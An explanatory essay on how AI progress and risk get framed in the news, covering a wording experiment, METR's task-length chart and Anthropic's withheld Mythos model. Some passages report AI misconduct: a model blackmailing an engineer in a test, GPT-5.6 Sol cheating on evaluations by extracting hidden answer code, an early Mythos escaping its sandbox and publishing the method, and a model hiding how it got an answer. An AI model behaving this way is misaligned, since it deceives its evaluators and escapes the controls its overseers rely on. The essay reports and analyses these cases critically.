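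Two groups read about language models (175 people with human terms, 162 without), and two read about recommendation systems such as those that suggest films (191 and 190). A "Doomsday" group of 97 read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. The researchers used this group to check whether a single session could change anyone's mind. Everyone took a comprehension test, and the researchers discarded the answers of people who got fewer than seven of nine questions right.

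The researchers reported Bayes factors, which here compare how likely the data are if the wording has an effect with how likely they are if it has none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is little or no effect. When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, 12 of 13 measures favoured no effect of the wording and the other was inconclusive. The measures covered blame for harms, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, the value of safety testing and AI's overall impact on society.

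After reading, the Doomsday group did take a less positive view of AI's impact on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (a factor of about 37). Their views on how much users and developers are to blame for harm, and on AI replacing human work, hardly changed. These results suggest that what a text reports about AI affects readers' views more than whether it uses verbs normally applied to people.

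The experiment gives weaker evidence about fear of losing control, the question closest to the blackmail test. The measure of that fear was inconclusive both for the language-model texts alone and for the Doomsday group, so it may be too blunt to detect an effect of wording even if there is one. The Doomsday group's result on safety testing also calls for some caution, because the group had no comparison group of its own and the questions on testing differed before and after the reading. Part of the change may come from the different questions. The result on overall impact is more reliable, since participants answered the same question both times.

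Hou and colleagues point out that one session would miss a small effect that could build up over months of exposure, or matter because so many people read about AI. People recruited from an online survey platform are also not typical of the public. The edited texts were neutral explanations of how the technology works, so the experiment did not test whether wording changes how people react to an alarming finding. It also cannot show whether mentalistic terms are accurate, which was the main concern in *Lessons from a Chimp*, because a term can be misleading even if it doesn't change readers' opinions.

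A closer test would use the blackmail result itself. One group would read that Claude chose to blackmail an engineer, and another that it generated an email threatening to disclose an affair. A third group would read the first wording plus a sentence explaining that the testers had left the model no other way to avoid replacement. If that sentence changed readers' reactions more than the difference in wording did, the omissions in the headlines would be a more serious problem than their language.

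## METR's chart of how long a task AI can complete

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, introduced the best-known chart of AI progress in March 2025 and has kept adding new models. The chart shows how long a software task can be before a model fails at it half the time, and that length has grown from seconds to many hours since 2019. Each point summarises about a thousand test runs. Forecasters, investors and governments have used the chart, and METR's staff have repeatedly had to explain what it does not mean.

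### How a model gets its point

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They measured it using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Converting data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a financial program run 30 times faster, one of the longer tasks, takes eight hours.

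METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, in over 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, and the researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. Each model then attempted every task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. (METR now runs each task six times.)

Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

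p(success) = σ((log h − log t) × β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero, so the model has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its horizon. If the logarithms are natural, the odds of success are (h/t) to the power β.

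Finally, the researchers plotted each model's horizon against its release date, using a vertical axis on which each equal step up multiplies the horizon by the same factor. The points fell close to a straight line, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The horizon had doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in this slope than in any single point. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the slope barely changes.

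### One curve, three headlines

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two figures determine the whole curve. The longer horizon is 10.7 times the shorter one, and an 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. So 10.7 to the power β must equal 4, which makes β about 0.58. A one-hour task is 4.8 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so the odds of success are 4.8 to the power 0.58, or about 2.5 to 1, which is a success rate of about 71%.

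A journalist could build an accurate headline on any of the three figures.

| Figure | Possible headline | What a reader would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success at 4 hours 49 minutes | AI can now do nearly five hours of expert work | At that length it fails as often as it succeeds |
| 80% success at 27 minutes | AI is reliable for less than half an hour of work | It often succeeds at tasks ten times as long |
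| 71% success at one hour | AI completes seven in ten hour-long tasks | How quickly success falls as tasks get longer |

Rewriting the last headline as "AI fails three in ten hour-long tasks" would be equivalence framing, because it gives the same information. Choosing which row to report is emphasis framing, because each row gives a different point on the curve and nobody can work out the rest from one point. Any two rows are enough to work out the curve, so a writer could remove most of the problem by printing a second number.

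The choice between the 50% and 80% horizons also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. GPT-5, which came out a few months before Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (tdo, 2025). From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes.

One reader of the thread took GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80% success as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. The scenario's steepest curve reached four hours at the same success rate by the end of 2025, and the reader did not expect any model that year to have eight times GPT-5's horizon. None did, but METR's 80% chart put Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours early in 2026, a few months later than the curve projected.

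The slow growth at 80% may also partly reflect the method. In a January 2026 note for METR on the chart's limits, one of the original paper's main authors explained that the two horizons are not independent estimates, because a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit results on short and long tasks separately. A model that gets better at very long tasks gets a flatter curve, which can lower its 80% horizon even if it does no worse on short ones.

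### Who used the chart, and how they read it

Anson Ho (2025) noted in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that one of the forecasts behind *AI 2027* extended the trend in time horizons to estimate when AI would outperform the best human programmers. Such forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions. According to METR's January note, changing a single parameter in the *AI 2027* team's model, which sets how much the growth in time horizons speeds up, can move the predicted date of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

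Wall Street investors study the chart too. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI companies have competed for higher scores and spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, hoping to continue the curve. Its reporter wrote that it was perhaps only a slight exaggeration to say the chart was holding up the global stock market. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, written to brief policymakers, gave a more modest estimate. It said AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks about half an hour long, which matches METR's 80% horizons of the time rather than its 50% horizons.

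Other readers changed the meaning of the measure when they repeated it. The newsletter Faster, Please!, in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, described METR as testing how long AI systems can handle difficult tasks "autonomously". The radio station Coast FM, in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), told listeners that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. Even a specialist source can be imprecise. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* first calls the figure the longest task a model can complete, and describes the fitted curve only afterwards.

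METR answers most of these misreadings on the web page that carries the chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long a model works, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon cannot do every two-hour task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who gave a model every two-hour job could therefore fix only some of the failures by rerunning it.

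"Twice as good" is also wrong because the tasks are nearly all computing work. METR extended the method to other domains in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) and found broadly similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. According to the January note, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

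Ho adds that real tasks often depend on knowledge that nobody has given the model. An email takes far less than an hour to write, but a good reply may require remembering a conversation from last month. METR's tasks come with everything a newcomer needs, so METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelance contractor, not for someone who knows the project.

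Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected to the widespread belief that METR had shown human-level AI to be five years away. The five-year figure comes from the abstract of METR's paper, which extrapolates that within that time AI will be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month, if the results generalise to real work. Readers left out the condition and took "many software tasks" to mean most jobs.

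In February 2026, *MIT Technology Review* published "This is the most misunderstood graph in AI". In *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, Derek Thompson (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR's technical staff, who says in that article that there are "a bunch of ways that people are reading too much into the graph". Thompson considers AI's progress incredible, but he thinks the chart lost precision as it became a meme.

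In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus mainly criticized the people who were alarmed when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours. He pointed out that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that the chart covers only software, and that few exponential trends last.

METR agrees with the first two points. On reliability, it replies that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 204 days, about as fast as the 50% horizon, so a stricter standard gives shorter horizons but a similar growth rate. It cannot show that this holds at 99%, because that would require around 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. Marcus's warning about extrapolation is harder to answer. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and it has seen no slowdown,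 but neither fact guarantees that the trend will continue.

### Logarithmic axes and error bars

The vertical axis is also a problem, because a logarithmic scale makes explosive growth look steady. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On a linear axis 10 centimetres tall with Opus 4.6 at the top, GPT-4 would sit about half a millimetre above zero and GPT-5 at 2.5 centimetres. On a logarithmic axis of the same height starting at 30 seconds, GPT-4 would be at nearly 3 centimetres and GPT-5 at about 8.

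A reader who commented on Marcus's article had this backwards, claiming the same data on a linear axis would show "steady incremental gains". Such mistakes are common. In 2020 Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed Americans the same coronavirus deaths on a linear or a logarithmic chart and asked a basic question about the numbers. About 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. The effect on opinions is less certain. Romano's group found differences in worry and policy preferences. A similar Canadian experiment that year, by Semra Sevi and colleagues, found no effect on support for confinement. Those charts showed a threat people already knew about, so a chart of an unfamiliar technology may influence people more, or may just confuse them.

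A logarithmic axis also makes the uncertainty look smaller. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. On a linear chart, the part of the error bar above the estimate would be nearly eight times as long as the part below it, but on METR's logarithmic chart it is about twice as long. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence of where its ability ended.

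Organisations sometimes leave out such ranges for fear of seeming unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, on how stating uncertainty affects trust. When people saw a numerical range around a figure such as the unemployment rate, they noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. A vague verbal statement that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

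This is encouraging for METR, which had already put the range first for one model. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave a horizon "between 75m and 350m", with the point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes in brackets. However, the upper limit of Opus 4.6's horizon was 13 times the lower one, and official statistics rarely have a range that wide. Readers might trust such a figure much less, and they would be right to rely on it less.

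### Is the measurement itself sound?

Most of the criticism so far concerns how people read the chart. But Nathan Witkin criticized the data itself in *Against the METR graph*, in the newsletter Transformer, and concluded that the chart's problems could not be fixed.

Witkin's strongest objection is to METR's measurements of how long the tasks take humans. METR recruited its professionals mainly through its staff's own contacts, and Witkin estimated that it had about three successful attempts per task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, which he thought gave most of them a reason to go slowly. They were also working on unfamiliar material. When METR tried tasks from its own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors. If the professionals were too slow, the chart overstates the length of the tasks and therefore the capability of the models.

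The errors may not all point that way. Ho thinks the pay scheme gave people a reason to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a better-paid task. METR discarded failed attempts, and it points out in its January note that counting them as evidence of difficulty would have lengthened the estimated task times. Still, the gap between contractors and METR's engineers is large, and anyone who takes "human time" to mean an expert's time in a familiar job should reduce the horizons a great deal.

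METR's main defence is that such errors move the whole line up or down without changing the doubling time. Witkin replied that the errors could vary with task length. An expert can save almost no time on a three-second task but may save hours on a long one, which would make the true slope shallower.

From GPT-2's 2 seconds to o3's 110 minutes, the horizon doubled nearly 12 times. If the human times are right for the shortest tasks but five times too long for tasks near o3's horizon, a little over two of those doublings disappear, and the doubling time rises from about 7 months to about 8.5. If they are 18 times too long, it rises to about 10.5. Growth would still be exponential and fast. The apparent acceleration since 2024 is more vulnerable to such errors because it covers fewer doublings and depends on long tasks. METR's January note acknowledges that most of the longer tasks lack measured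 human times, so a consistent error there could distort the trend for 2025.

Witkin also noted that many of the tasks, and some of their solutions, were public, so models may have seen the answers in training. He thought this could affect almost two thirds of the tasks METR took from its largest source. He added that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the "messier" half of the tasks, which more closely resemble real work. Kwa and colleagues had also found that models did worse on messier tasks, but that they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. METR did not comment on Witkin's article before it appeared, and it has not fully answered the point about public solutions in its published work.

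Later work shows how much the choice of tasks and curve matters. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks (METR, 2026). Opus 4.5's horizon rose by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%, so Opus 4.5's horizon went from just over twice GPT-5's to about one and a half times. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to relax METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then get steadily harder. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps cover the same distance on the chart. The 71% in the worked example depends on METR's simpler assumption, so it is approximate.

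Witkin's criticisms justify wide error bars on any one model's estimate and some doubt about the recent acceleration, but the growth in task length from seconds to hours is too large for the known errors to explain. In METR's January note, the author similarly stands by the long-run slope while admitting that he does not know whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the rule for cheating

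In June 2026, a scoring decision affected a model's measured time horizon more than the model's ability did. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden methods instead of solving the task. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules.

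| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

All three rows come from the same runs. Like a frame, the scoring rule changes the impression without changing what the model did, but the rows are not equivalent descriptions because each measures something different. Counting cheating as failure shows what the model achieved within the rules, and may understate what it could have done honestly. Counting it as success shows how often the model satisfied the scorer by any means. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why that row's upper limit exceeds five working years.

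METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

News headlines emphasized different parts of the result. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) focused on the scoring method, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* focused on the cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* covered both, and the article described 270 hours as "nearly seven full-time human work weeks". This comparison helps readers picture the number, but it also makes the least reliable of the three figures the easiest to remember.

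METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported such open misbehaviour and so would probably notice something worse. METR would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, since that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. The argument is coherent, but it makes both good and bad behaviour difficult to interpret without knowing how closely the model was watched. Readers also have reason to be cautious because OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR disclosed this, said the review changed none of its conclusions, and warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

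### Longer tasks and real work

By then METR was running out of hard tasks for the chart. In May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November 2026 it published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, gave more prominence to the models' weak judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both titles fairly describe the study, which found rapid progress on tasks whose answers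 a computer can check and much less success on other tasks.

The same week, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compared projections from the chart with records of how staff at AI companies use their own models. He calculated that on real work, models reached 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that extend METR's trend using a general index of AI capability were 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI.

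Part of that gap comes from a difference in units. METR's hours measure how long a task takes a contractor new to the project, and Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times faster. Even with the full tenfold adjustment, the projections are still three to four times too high, probably because real work is messier than a test that a computer can score. His figures also depend on his own adjustments to OpenAI's data and on a projection beyond what METR had measured. They are therefore better evidence against using the chart to predict how much work AI will take over than against METR's record of how models performed on its tasks.

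## A company says its own model is too dangerous to release

When a company warns about a product it has not released, outsiders usually cannot test the product themselves. They have to decide how far to believe the company, and they can disagree widely even when they all understand the warning. OpenAI created this situation in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, and many people judged its warning by how OpenAI's had turned out.

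### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 could continue whatever text a user typed, often fluently enough to pass for a news story. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. In February 2019, OpenAI published a small version and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, gave "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason and called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from the press.

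The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that some researchers thought this a wise precaution and others a publicity stunt. Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, thought that holding the model back did little good because others could easily replicate it, but that doing so might set a useful precedent. In August 2019, two researchers from Brown University did replicate it, publishing their own version of the full model, which they built with about $50,000 of computing.

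OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Its claim about the model's abilities had held up better than its fear of misuse. In a study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*.

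Jack Clark, who ran policy at OpenAI during the staged release, later co-founded Anthropic with Dario Amodei and other former colleagues. A sceptic may conclude that the same people were repeating a trick that had won them attention, while a more sympathetic reader may conclude that they had held the same worry for seven years.

### What Anthropic claimed, and what nobody could check

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 with a plan to use it defensively. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic claimed that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting such flaws. It did not plan to make Mythos generally available, but it hoped to release models of this class once it had safeguards that could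 block their most dangerous outputs. Describing Mythos as "too dangerous to release" omits that condition, as the same description did for GPT-2.

At the start, Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free usage, gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, and committed to reporting within 90 days on what it had learned. Once the free usage ran out, partners would pay five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

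*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it was not selling. Anthropic described a few flaws that the software's maintainers had already repaired. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint of a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the text has not changed. This method lets outsiders verify a claim later without helping attackers now, but it covers only the flaws that Anthropic chose to fingerprint.

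In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie compared the announcement to a highlight reel and wanted to know about the model's mistakes. Anthropic had reported that human reviewers agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but not how often the model flagged sound code as faulty. Schneier and Lie added that when other researchers tested similar models, the ones that caught nearly every real flaw also reported plausible but nonexistent flaws in corrected code.

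Suppose a model finds 2,000 real flaws and an expert needs half an hour to check each report. If the model produced 2,500 reports in all, checking them would take 1,250 hours, which a small team could manage in weeks. If it produced 100,000, checking them would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 working years. It would be true to say that either model found "thousands of flaws", but only the first would be much use to an attacker or a defender without a large staff.

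Reporting beyond the headlines put the model's results in context. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that the most celebrated discovery, a 27-year-old flaw in a system known for its security, came from 1,000 runs costing $20,000 in total. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos built a working attack in 72% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 did so in less than 1%. However, the test involved only one of the browser's several layers of defence, so the attacks would not have given anyone control of a user's computer. Most of the successes also relied on two flaws that Firefox's developers had since fixed.

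The system card also gave readers a different reason for alarm. When researchers asked an early version of Mythos to try to escape from a secure test environment, it succeeded and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites. Anthropic nevertheless considered the final version its best-behaved model so far. It compared Mythos to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients into more dangerous places.

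### Disclosure, emergency, marketing or politics

Security researchers who find a flaw normally tell the software's maker first and publish the details once it is fixed. Schneier and Lie saw Project Glasswing as the kind of responsible disclosure their field had long urged, and they saw the decision to hold the model back as evidence of seriousness. But they objected to a private company making that decision and choosing which of the world's critical systems to defend first. Its 50 or so partners, they argued, could not replace the expertise of people who work on medical devices, industrial controls or regional banks. They wanted independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures and funded access for academics.

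Some maintainers of widely used software already thought they were facing an emergency. The Decoder quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, as saying that AI-written security reports had been obvious rubbish until about a month earlier, when "the world switched". Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Their testimony is valuable because neither man was selling Mythos, but they were describing AI tools in general, so it supports Anthropic's account of the trend more than its account of Mythos. Simon Willison, who had recommended the Claude Opus 4 system card as science fiction, wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to create buzz, but that he expected the caution to be justified this time.

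Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the announcement "fear-based marketing", though he acknowledged that some of the safety concerns were real. In remarks quoted in Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then sells shelters for $100 million to customers it chooses. The comparison is unfair about the money, since Anthropic was giving away the first $100 million of usage, but accurate in that Anthropic was choosing its customers and would later charge them.

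Altman was not a neutral critic. His company competes with Anthropic, and Schneier and Lie noted that it had also just declined to release a security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the general public. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that in 2023 he signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He could still be right about Anthropic, and he may know better than most people how such warnings can benefit a company.

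His charge was also political, since he thought fear was an effective way to justify leaving AI in the hands of a few supposedly trustworthy people. Anthropic did draw political conclusions in the announcement. It presented the model's abilities as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI, and offered to help governments assess the risks. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects, which would reduce Anthropic's control. A company can use a true finding to argue for policies that suit it, so the politics alone do not show that Anthropic exaggerated.

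There were also commercial reasons to hold Mythos back. Understanding AI points out that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion to $30 billion in under two months, and that the company was already limiting customers' usage at busy hours because it was short of computing power. A leaked draft of the announcement had described the model as very expensive to run. A limited release would also give competitors less chance to study it. Anthropic could have had all these motives and still been right about the danger.

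### What independent tests changed

Governments disagreed about the threat but agreed that they needed someone other than Anthropic to verify it, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to the model and had been running the same kinds of test on AI systems since 2023, so it could supply the comparison figures that readers of a single announcement lack.

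AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, called the model a step up in a field already improving quickly. Mythos solved 73% of expert-level puzzles of a kind that no model could solve a year earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

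A month later, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports. GPT-5.5 also completed the network attack in three of ten attempts, while the newer figure for Mythos was six in ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had managed before, in three of ten attempts. With ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of 7% to 65%, and six with 26% to 88%, so these counts are too small to establish which model was better at the network attack.

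The long-term comparison is more informative. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of security tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 were both well ahead of either trend, but AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

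Neither round of tests established how much real-world damage the models could do. The simulated network had no active defences, and AISI could not determine whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* puts this limit at the top. AISI had confirmed a claim about ability, but the danger, as with GPT-2, also depended on who would have access, how well they would be monitored and how quickly others would fix their software.

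The evidence mostly shifted sceptics from asking whether Mythos could do what Anthropic claimed to asking whether it was special. In April, Schneier and Lie wrote that it was unclear how much of an advance the new models were, and that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller public models. In May, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported AISI's finding without disputing it and stressed that GPT-5.5 was available to everyone. By June, when Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* collected the public evidence, sceptics were arguing that a model as capable as Mythos had gone on general sale and no catastrophe had followed.

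The release of GPT-5.5 complicates both sides' arguments. Anthropic had correctly predicted that others would soon have the same abilities, but because GPT-5.5 was on general sale within five weeks, withholding Mythos gained defenders little time. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the danger was small, though it gets somewhat stronger with every month that passes. OpenAI's safeguards, the repairs made in the meantime or the slowness of criminals could each explain why none has happened.

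Anthropic later widened access. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimated that an attack on a typical partner could affect more than 100 million people, and in October 2026 the company opened three levels of access to qualified security professionals. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* relays a *Financial Times* report that AISI had no access to a successor, Mythos 5.1, for testing before its release. In a letter to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, among others, the British politician Darren Jones said the debate ran from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype" and argued that governments had to step in either way.

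### When a warning costs something

Economists have a way to judge how much weight to give a warning like Anthropic's. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers employers who cannot tell which applicants are able. If education is harder for less able people, a degree reveals ability even if the education taught nothing useful, because the less able do not find it worth the effort. Such an act, called a costly signal, is informative only if it is harder or more expensive for those who would be faking.

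For an AI firm that withholds a model and warns the public, the condition is:

cost of withholding a dangerous model < benefit of being believed < cost of withholding a safe one

A firm that withholds a safe model gives up all the model's sales, but a firm that withholds a dangerous one gives up little, because releasing it would also bring lawsuits and disgrace. The table uses invented amounts and assumes a firm that cares only about money and would gain $200 million from the publicity of a warning.

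| | Firm with plenty of computing power | Firm short of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost by withholding a safe model | $500 million | $100 million |
| Gain from publicity | $200 million | $200 million |
| What the firm does with a safe model | Releases it | Withholds it |
| What withholding reveals about the model | It is probably dangerous | Almost nothing |

The shortage of computing power matters because, if Anthropic could not have served many customers anyway, it would have given up little revenue by withholding the model, and the decision would be weaker evidence of danger. Its actual position was probably between the two columns. It could have sold the model at a high price to anyone willing to pay, and chose not to. It also gave partners scarce computing power, although free usage costs a company less than its face value. The decision deserves more weight as evidence than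 a press release, but less than the same decision by a company with spare computing power.

Psychologists have also studied "stealing thunder", in which someone discloses damaging information about themselves before an opponent can. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle, 1993) found that mock jurors were less inclined to find a defendant guilty when his own lawyer, rather than the prosecution, first mentioned his earlier convictions. *Stealing Thunder* (Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen, 2005) found that people rated a company in crisis as more credible when it broke the bad news itself, and that those who found it more credible thought the crisis less severe.

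These findings suggest that Anthropic's account of the escaped model improved its reputation and made the incident seem less serious than a leak would have. But when Mara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Williams repeated the courtroom experiment in 2003, the advantage disappeared once the opposing lawyer told the jurors that the defence was using a tactic on them. Altman made much the same accusation against Anthropic. The comparison is also imperfect because admitting that a product is alarmingly powerful also advertises it, whereas a criminal record does nothing for a defendant. Anthropic's less flattering disclosures, such as the model's attempts to hide how it had obtained an answer, are closer to what the psychologists studied.

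### A resignation and an essay

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts on X accusing Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He appeared to be losing money by giving the warning. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he also claimed that many executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private.

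Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees' shares vest (become theirs to keep) after six. He told Axios that he left before any of his had vested, which Mills (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasts him with people who spoke out only after cashing in, and adds that he still held OpenAI stock. In economic terms, leaving this early is a good signal of sincerity, because anyone who wanted to profit from exaggerating Anthropic's power would have waited two more months.

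A sacrifice can show that someone sincerely holds a belief, but not that the belief is correct. Coxon's evidence is strongest on his colleagues' private opinions, which he could observe directly. In Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he is more measured about Anthropic's conduct than his posts suggest. He had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared what pressure would do later. People who saw only the posts, which had over 115 million views, would have missed that.

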